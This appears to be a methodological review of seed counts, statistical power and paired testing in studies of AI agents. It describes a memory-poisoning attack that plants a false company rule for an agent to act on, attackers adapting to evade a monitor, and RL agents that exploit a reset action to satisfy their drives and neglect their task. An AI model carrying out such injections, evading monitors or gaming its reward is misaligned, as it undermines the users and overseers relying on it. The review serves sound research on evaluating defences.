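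Studies of language-model agents vary widely in how many seeds they use. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used a search algorithm to look for attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and compared two ways for the algorithm to recognise situations it had already explored. Over five seeds, one method averaged 1.8 suspicious episodes per run and the other 4.6, but single runs ranged from 0 to 16 and neither method did consistently better.

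The second method's lead comes entirely from seed 42, which produced 16 episodes. The other four seeds averaged 1.75, almost the same as the first method. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take nearly 50 seeds per method. Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude that results from a single seed are unreliable. They also observe that the averages settled after three or four seeds, but caution that this finding is based on adding the seeds in one particular order.

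Their test of reward bonuses is less convincing. The bonuses cut the number of suspicious episodes from 16 to 1, which Bhatt and colleagues describe as a 94% collapse, but they ran this test only on seed 42. On the other seeds, the method found fewer than two episodes on average even without bonuses, so almost any change that disturbed the lucky run on seed 42 could have caused a similar drop.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences against an attack that plants a false company rule in an agent's memory, to be acted on in a later session. With 40 runs per condition, Leong reports a power of 0.21 to distinguish a success rate of 0% from one of 10%, and asks readers to treat null results for moderate effects with caution.

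With 40 runs per condition and no successes in one condition, the other needs at least six for Fisher's exact test to give p < 0.05. A 10% success rate produces six or more in only 21% of experiments, and reaching 80% power would take 78 runs per condition. The study also made 108 comparisons, so the first Holm threshold requires eleven successes against none, which a 10% success rate produces less than 0.2% of the time. The sample was still large enough for what Leong set out to detect, since nearly every condition ended at 0 or 40 successes out of 40.

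### What more seeds cannot repair

Even a result of 40 out of 40 runs may hold only for one set-up. The agents in Leong's main experiment always chose their most likely output, so the 40 runs mostly tested whether the same computation repeats. For one model, removing a memory tool raised attack success from 0 of 40 to 40 of 40, but the result did not reproduce after a server restart. Another 400 runs before the restart would probably have given the same result as the first 40.

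The attack is also a sample of one. Leong wrote the malicious documents by hand, and every run used the same wording except when the study was testing the wording. For a claim about attacks in general, the unit of replication is the attack, so more seeds only measure this one more precisely. A follow-up shows that a bound measured on one request may not hold for a slightly different one. Three commercial models leaked nothing in 40 runs each when the user asked for a draft email, which puts the upper bound on each model's leak rate for that request at 7.2%. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, the same models leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs.

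A real attacker would also look for such differences. Leong's attacker can't observe the runs, so it can't learn from failure. In the signpost world, an attacker who noticed that the monitor halts agents on long detours would choose a wrong cell close to the usual route. The 30% success rate was measured without any such adjustment. Running the same attack on a thousand seeds would narrow the interval around 30%, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to an adaptive attacker's success rate. To estimate that rate, the experimenter has to let someone revise the attack against the finished defence, then measure the revised attack on new seeds.

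Finally, the test world may differ from the one where the agent will work. Leong's agents used simulated tools and a library of three documents, two of them malicious, and nearly every search returned the whole library. This guarantees that the agent sees the attack, which is useful for comparing defences but gives little evidence of how often an agent would come across it in a real archive. The agent may also change. Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the same 92 seeds and the same messages, and the guidance that had helped the older model made the newer one less likely to find the value.

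## Published grid-world experiments re-examined

Twenty or thirty shared seeds are enough to detect a large effect. But researchers often run the same seeds under many settings, so the number of runs can make an experiment look larger than it is. Two MiniGrid studies, a path-finding study and a study of a simulated air-defence game all reuse seeds this way.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

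Metoyer tested whether an agent neglects its task when it can satisfy its own needs directly. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step until the agent relieves it. The agent receives a reward when its drive, the sum of the squared needs, falls and a penalty when it rises, in addition to the ordinary task reward for completing the task. In half of the matched runs, the agent also has a reset action that sets all three needs to zero.

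The reset might seem to offer unlimited reward, but the total has a ceiling:

```
reward at step t     =  drive(t) − drive(t+1)

sum over an episode  =  drive(start) − drive(end)  ≤  3 × 0.5²  =  0.75
```

All the drives in between cancel, so an agent that fails its task earns at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it resets. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts per task and found that on each one an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and completing the task. An agent that maximised its reward would therefore complete its task.

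Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, for two million steps per run, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes in the last tenth of training. In both DoorKey and KeyCorridor, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, then walk to a goal (DoorKey) or pick up a ball (KeyCorridor). "Normalisation" in the table refers to a common step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. The p-values are one-sided because Metoyer predicted the direction in advance.

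| Task, growth of needs per step, normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | Fisher | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹² | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹² | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
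| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹² | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The agents with the reset did not press it compulsively. When needs grew slowly, they used it on 6% to 10% of steps in DoorKey, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among its seven actions at random. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which was enough to keep their needs low. In replays, they collected 93% to 96% of the reward ceiling. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that the frequent small rewards from resets overwhelm the rare reward for reaching the goal.

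### Eighty runs on twenty seeds

Metoyer summarises the DoorKey results as 2 of 80 runs solved with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The 80 runs come from four settings, each using the same 20 seed numbers (40 to 59). An unusual seed can therefore affect four runs, and both successes with the reset came from seed 48.

Because the settings share seeds, we can average the four differences for each seed. Eleven seeds have an average of 1, eight have 0.75, and seed 48 has 0.25. The overall effect is a loss of 86 percentage points, with a 95% t-interval over the 20 seeds from 77 to 95. Treating the 80 pairs as independent gives almost the same interval, so reusing seeds makes little difference to this estimate. However, the loss was much smaller in one setting (50 points) than in the other three (95 to 100 points).

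The reuse matters more for two of Metoyer's pooled tests. All 80 agents with the reset used it at least once per episode, and a binomial test on 80 runs gives p = (1/2)⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. With the seed as the unit of replication, the smallest possible p-value is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Metoyer also notes that this measure is weak, since a random agent would press the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode.

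The other pooled test compares agents that had only the task reward, which solved 11 of 20 seeds, with agents that had the reset. Fisher's test gives p = 0.0006 against one growth rate (1 of 20) and p = 0.00003 against both growth rates together (2 of 40). The second growth rate added no new seeds, so the more than twentyfold drop in p overstates the gain in evidence.

### Fisher's test and McNemar's test on the same runs

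Metoyer used Fisher's exact test, although the runs with and without the reset share their seeds. For 0 of 20 against 20 of 20, the two tests differ by a factor of about 130,000:

```
Fisher:    1 / C(40,20)  =  1 / 137,846,528,820  =  7.3 × 10⁻¹²
McNemar:   1 / 2^20      =  1 / 1,048,576        =  9.5 × 10⁻⁷
```

Each is the lowest one-sided p-value its test can give with 20 seeds per arm, so the factor between them comes from the tests, not from the data. Neither p-value is a literal measure of how certain the finding is, since a bug in the program would be far more likely than one in a million.

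One seed of 20 succeeded with the reset and 11 of 20 succeeded without it. The p-value from McNemar's test also depends on whether that one seed was among the eleven. The released results show that it was seed 48, which had failed without the reset, so the discordant seeds split eleven to one and p is 13/4,096, or 0.003. If seed 48 had also succeeded without the reset, as one of the eleven, the split would have been ten to none and p would have been 1/1,024, or 0.001.

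This weaker result is still significant after a correction for multiple tests. Metoyer applied Holm's method to 17 tests in that round of experiments. At least three of them have smaller p-values, so the threshold for this one is at least 0.05/14 = 0.0036.

### Whether runs with the same seed stay alike

Pairing runs by seed makes a comparison more precise only if the two runs on a seed tend to do well or badly together. The runs in Metoyer's study start out alike. Agents in all four reset settings first reached the goal at step 4,432 with seed 45 and at step 6,288 with seed 41. The program updates the agent's weights every 2,048 steps, so the seed 45 runs had already been through two updates with different rewards or normalisation, and the seed 41 runs three. Runs on other seeds diverged widely. With seed 43, the first success came as early as step 25,632 in one setting and as late as step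 1,187,264 in another.

Seed 48's results suggest that the seed may have a more lasting influence. It produced the only two successes when the reset carried no penalty, and it was one of three seeds that succeeded when each press carried a penalty of 0.01. If the seed had no influence, the two lone successes would fall on the same seed one time in twenty. However, this pattern was noticed after the fact, and it comes only from runs with the reset, whereas the pairing needs a correlation between runs with the reset and runs without it.

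The solve counts can't be used to calculate a correlation in four of the table's five rows, because every run without the reset succeeded, so those results didn't vary. In the remaining row, the correlation is −0.25. It would have been +0.21 if the only success with the reset had been on one of the eleven seeds that succeeded without it.

The press rates are more informative. Metoyer published each agent's rate at the end of training, including for agents whose button did nothing. With normalisation off, the correlation across seeds between the press rates of agents with a working button and those of agents with a non-working one is 0.15 when needs grow slowly and 0.00 when they grow fast. With 20 seeds, the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.55. These results show no sign of the correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 that Sharma found in the tax simulator.

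In these experiments, pairing probably added little precision, and Fisher's test may be roughly right. McNemar's test is safer because it doesn't assume that runs sharing a seed are independent. The effects are so large that both tests lead to the same conclusion.

### A price on the reset

Metoyer also tested a simple defence, a fixed penalty for every press. The agents solved DoorKey on 1 of 20 seeds with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of either 0.1 or 1. Compared seed by seed with the unpenalised reset, the 0.01 penalty added successes on seeds 43 and 45 and lost none (one-sided p = 0.25). The 0.1 penalty added successes on 19 seeds and lost none (p = 0.000002). It did not restore learning completely, since success averaged 60% over all of training, compared with 90% for agents that had no reset.

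Metoyer had predicted that the cost of 0.1 would fail, with only 3 of 20 seeds solved. Of the 23 registered hypotheses, 9 were not supported, and Metoyer reports all of them, which makes it less likely that the successful predictions are a favourable selection. We have only Metoyer's word for when the predictions were fixed, because nobody else held a dated copy.

### The follow-up and its different seed panels

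In a second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer asked whether a computer search would find rewards that resist the reset. This time a public, timestamped record shows that the plan came before the results. CMA-ES, a search method that concentrates its guesses near earlier successes, and random search each produced 120 candidate rewards. Each candidate's score, from 0 to 1, was the success rate averaged over all of training, using three seeds on each of two tasks.

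Metoyer then retrained the best three candidates of each method on ten fresh seeds per task. The CMA-ES finalists' scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18, and the random-search finalists' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.11. Every CMA-ES finalist had ranked above every random-search finalist on three seeds, but the order reversed on the fresh seeds.

We would expect this fall when a search picks the highest of 120 noisy scores. The other finalists rose, which selection can't explain, but the fresh seeds might. The CMA-ES finalists ran on seeds 1900 to 1909 and the random-search finalists on 3900 to 3909, so one group may have had easier seeds. Running all six on the same ten seeds would have ruled this out.

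The winning CMA-ES reward did not protect the agent from the reset. Agents solved DoorKey on all 20 seeds (2020 to 2039) without the reset and on 4 with it, and the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search had never included the reset, so it had not selected against rewards exploitable through the reset.

Metoyer analysed these runs as unpaired because the same seed gave different results on different types of processor. In a check of 64 identical runs, all the AMD machines gave one result and all the Intel machines gave another. This is a good reason to expect little from pairing, but it doesn't rule out a paired test, which needs only shared seeds, not exact replay. Sixteen seeds changed from solved to unsolved and none changed the other way, which gives a one-sided McNemar p of 0.000015.

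Another comparison is between agents run on different panels of seeds. Agents with the searched reward and the reset scored 0.136, while agents with only the task reward, run on seeds 2000 to 2019, scored 0.286. This suggests that a drive the agent can satisfy by itself is worse than no drive, but Metoyer mentions the difference in seeds and did not test the gap.

The caution is justified. The task-only scores had a standard deviation of 0.333, so their average has a standard error of about 0.074. Even if the other average were known exactly, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.150 would run from −0.01 to 0.31. Task-only agents with the same PPO settings had scored 0.438 on the 20 seeds of the first study. The two panels were run on different machines, and their task-only averages differ by 0.152, about as much as the gap itself, although the agent is meant to be the same. The first study supports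 the claim better, because task-only agents scored 0.438 and agents with the reset scored 0.042 on the same 20 seeds.

### Twenty-one attacks on thirty worlds

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, described earlier, each of the four agents sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it, and an attack slightly alters this view at every time step. Ten of the 21 attack settings use the network's gradients to find the most damaging alteration, taking either one gradient step or ten smaller ones. The other 11 add random noise or blank out part of the input.

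Success is the share of agents that reach their goals within 64 steps, so 30 episodes with four agents each give 120 outcomes per setting. Without an attack, 115 ordinary agents (95.8%) and 116 agents trained against attacks (96.7%) succeeded. Treating the outcomes as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from 4 percentage points lower with that training to 6 points higher. An interval that accounted for dependence could be wider, because agents in the same episode block each other's way, or narrower, because both groups faced the same worlds.

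The study evaluates every method on a pool of seeds that neither training nor the choice of the final network had touched. It computes each seed as

```
seed  =  50000 + 13·k + 7·n_adv
```

for an episode in "cell (a, ε, k)", where a is the attack and ε its strength. The paper defines neither k nor n_adv. The most natural reading is that k numbers the 30 episodes and n_adv is the number of agents under attack. If k numbered the attack settings instead, all 30 episodes in a setting would have the same seed, which would contradict the description of a seed pool.

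The formula includes neither the attack nor its strength, so if n_adv was the same throughout, all 21 settings used the same 30 seeds and therefore the same 30 worlds. This makes comparisons between attacks fair, since none was tested on easier maps. However, if n_adv was zero in the episodes without an attack and four in the others, the two groups shared no seeds, because 28 is not a multiple of 13. Comparisons between methods would still be paired, but the fall from 95.8% to 2.5% under attack would come from comparing different worlds.

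The shared worlds also make the pooled average less precise. The 21 settings have 30 episodes each, or 630 in total, but if the maps happen to be easy, they are easy in all 21 settings. If two outcomes from the same world have a correlation of 0.1, the 630 episodes are as informative about average success as 210 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are as informative as 57.

The study uses this average to compare two ways of training. Adv-PPO trains agents on altered observations, and Adv-PPO+MACER adds a further round that makes their choices less sensitive to noise. The second method raised average success under attack by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9. The interval comes from resampling the 21 attack settings, so it measures how the gain varies between attacks on these worlds but doesn't measure how it would vary on other worlds. Resampling also treats the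 settings as a random sample of attacks, although many are the same attack at different strengths. For a claim about new worlds, it would be better to average the 21 differences within each world and compute an interval from the 30 averages.

A claim about the training methods requires repeated training runs. The ordinary agents and the Adv-PPO agents each come from one training run. The study repeated only the additional round, using three seeds, all starting from an Adv-PPO network. Success rates under the worst attack were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, published as 77.5% ± 6.0%, where 6.0% is the standard deviation. A t-interval from these three runs extends from about 63% to 92%. The whole interval is above the single Adv-PPO run's 59.2%, but how much Adv-PPO results vary between training runs is unknown.

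The experimenters chose the final Adv-PPO network by its success against the same two gradient attacks that make up ten of the test settings, so those settings don't test it on new attacks, even with fresh seeds. Ordinary agents did worst against the single-step attack, with 2.5% success. The ten-step attack is usually considered stronger, but at the same strength, and even with five attempts per episode, it left them with 72.5% success. The ranking of attacks may therefore depend on how well each one was tuned to this task.

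### Thirty shared seeds in a continuous arena

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, averaged within seeds before computing intervals. Four defenders and two or four intruders move continuously through a flat arena of 100 by 100 units, not on a grid, with limits on speed and acceleration. A language model chooses tasks once per simulated second, such as chasing an intruder or guarding a position, and a conventional controller steers ten times per second. The simulation pauses while the models answer. A breach occurs when an intruder enters the protected region within 40 seconds.

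The study compares three teams. In the commander team, one model gives orders to every defender. In the consensus team, each defender's model influences its bids for tasks, and an auction settles conflicts. Defenders in the independent team bid the same way but hold no auction. Each team played the same 30 seeds with both numbers of intruders under five network conditions, making 900 episodes in total. Whether a message is lost depends only on the seed, the link and the time, and a separate random stream picks the defender that sends false reports, so these random events match across teams.

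In the conditions without false reports, intruders breached the region in 32% of episodes against the commander team, 29% against the independent team and 15% against the consensus team. Each team played 240 such episodes, eight on each of 30 seeds. Ullah and colleagues took the difference between two teams on each seed and computed a t-interval from the 30 differences. The commander team's breach rate was 17 percentage points higher than the consensus team's, with an interval from 9 to 24. Treating all 480 episodes as independent would give an interval of almost the same width. Either the seed has little effect here, or pairing gains about as much precision as is lost because episodes on the same seed are alike.

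The effects of network faults are less certain. The table shows how much each fault changed the breach rate, in percentage points, compared with a perfect network.

| Fault | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 (−6 to 26) | 0 (−15 to 15) | +8 (−6 to 23) |
| False reports from one defender | +12 (−4 to 27) | +5 (−6 to 16) | +3 (−14 to 21) |
| Short radio range | +18 (1 to 36) | −2 (−13 to 10) | +12 (−3 to 26) |

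Only one of the nine intervals excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Ullah and colleagues conclude that degraded networks hurt the commander team most. The estimates agree with this, but the claim requires comparing the teams directly, which they did for short radio range. The commander team's breach rate rose by 20 points more than the consensus team's (interval 2 to 38) and by 7 points more than the independent team's (−16 to 30). For that fault, the first comparison supports their conclusion, but it remains uncertain whether the commander team was hurt more than the independent team.

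All three intervals for false reports, the only deliberate attack in the table, include zero. An experiment with the same variation as in the burst-loss row would need roughly 140 seeds to detect a true rise of 10 points with 80% power.

A later part of the study uses only five seeds. It adds birds and civilian drones, and a defender that collides with one is lost. Teams with a cheaper model lost three to five defenders over the five episodes, never more than one per episode, while teams with a stronger model lost none. Even the largest of these differences, a loss in all five episodes against a loss in none, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. Ullah and colleagues also report percentages of the models' decisions. For example, the stronger model ignored intruders disguised as birds in 59% of answers. These percentages are based on hundreds of decisions, but the decisions all come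 from the same five episodes.

### What each design supports

The studies repeat different things, so a seed in one is not equivalent to a seed in another.

| Study | What it repeats | What the result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | 20 training runs per setting | PPO with these settings usually fails when the reset is free | Whether other learning algorithms or settings fail too |
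| *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* | 20 training runs with and without the reset | One searched reward is vulnerable to the reset | How often searches produce vulnerable rewards |
| *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* | 30 worlds, apparently shared by all attacks | These trained agents resist these attacks on new maps of the same kind | How reliably the training produces such agents |
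| Ullah and colleagues | 30 starting configurations | The consensus team has fewer breaches in this game | Whether this holds for other opponents or arenas |

Some of the remaining questions can be answered without new runs. Metoyer's per-seed tables were enough to find the eleven-to-one split and the weak correlation between press rates. Publishing the path-finding results by world and attack would let readers calculate an interval for new maps, and listing the seeds would show which settings share them. But finding out how reliably Adv-PPO produces robust agents requires training more of them from scratch.
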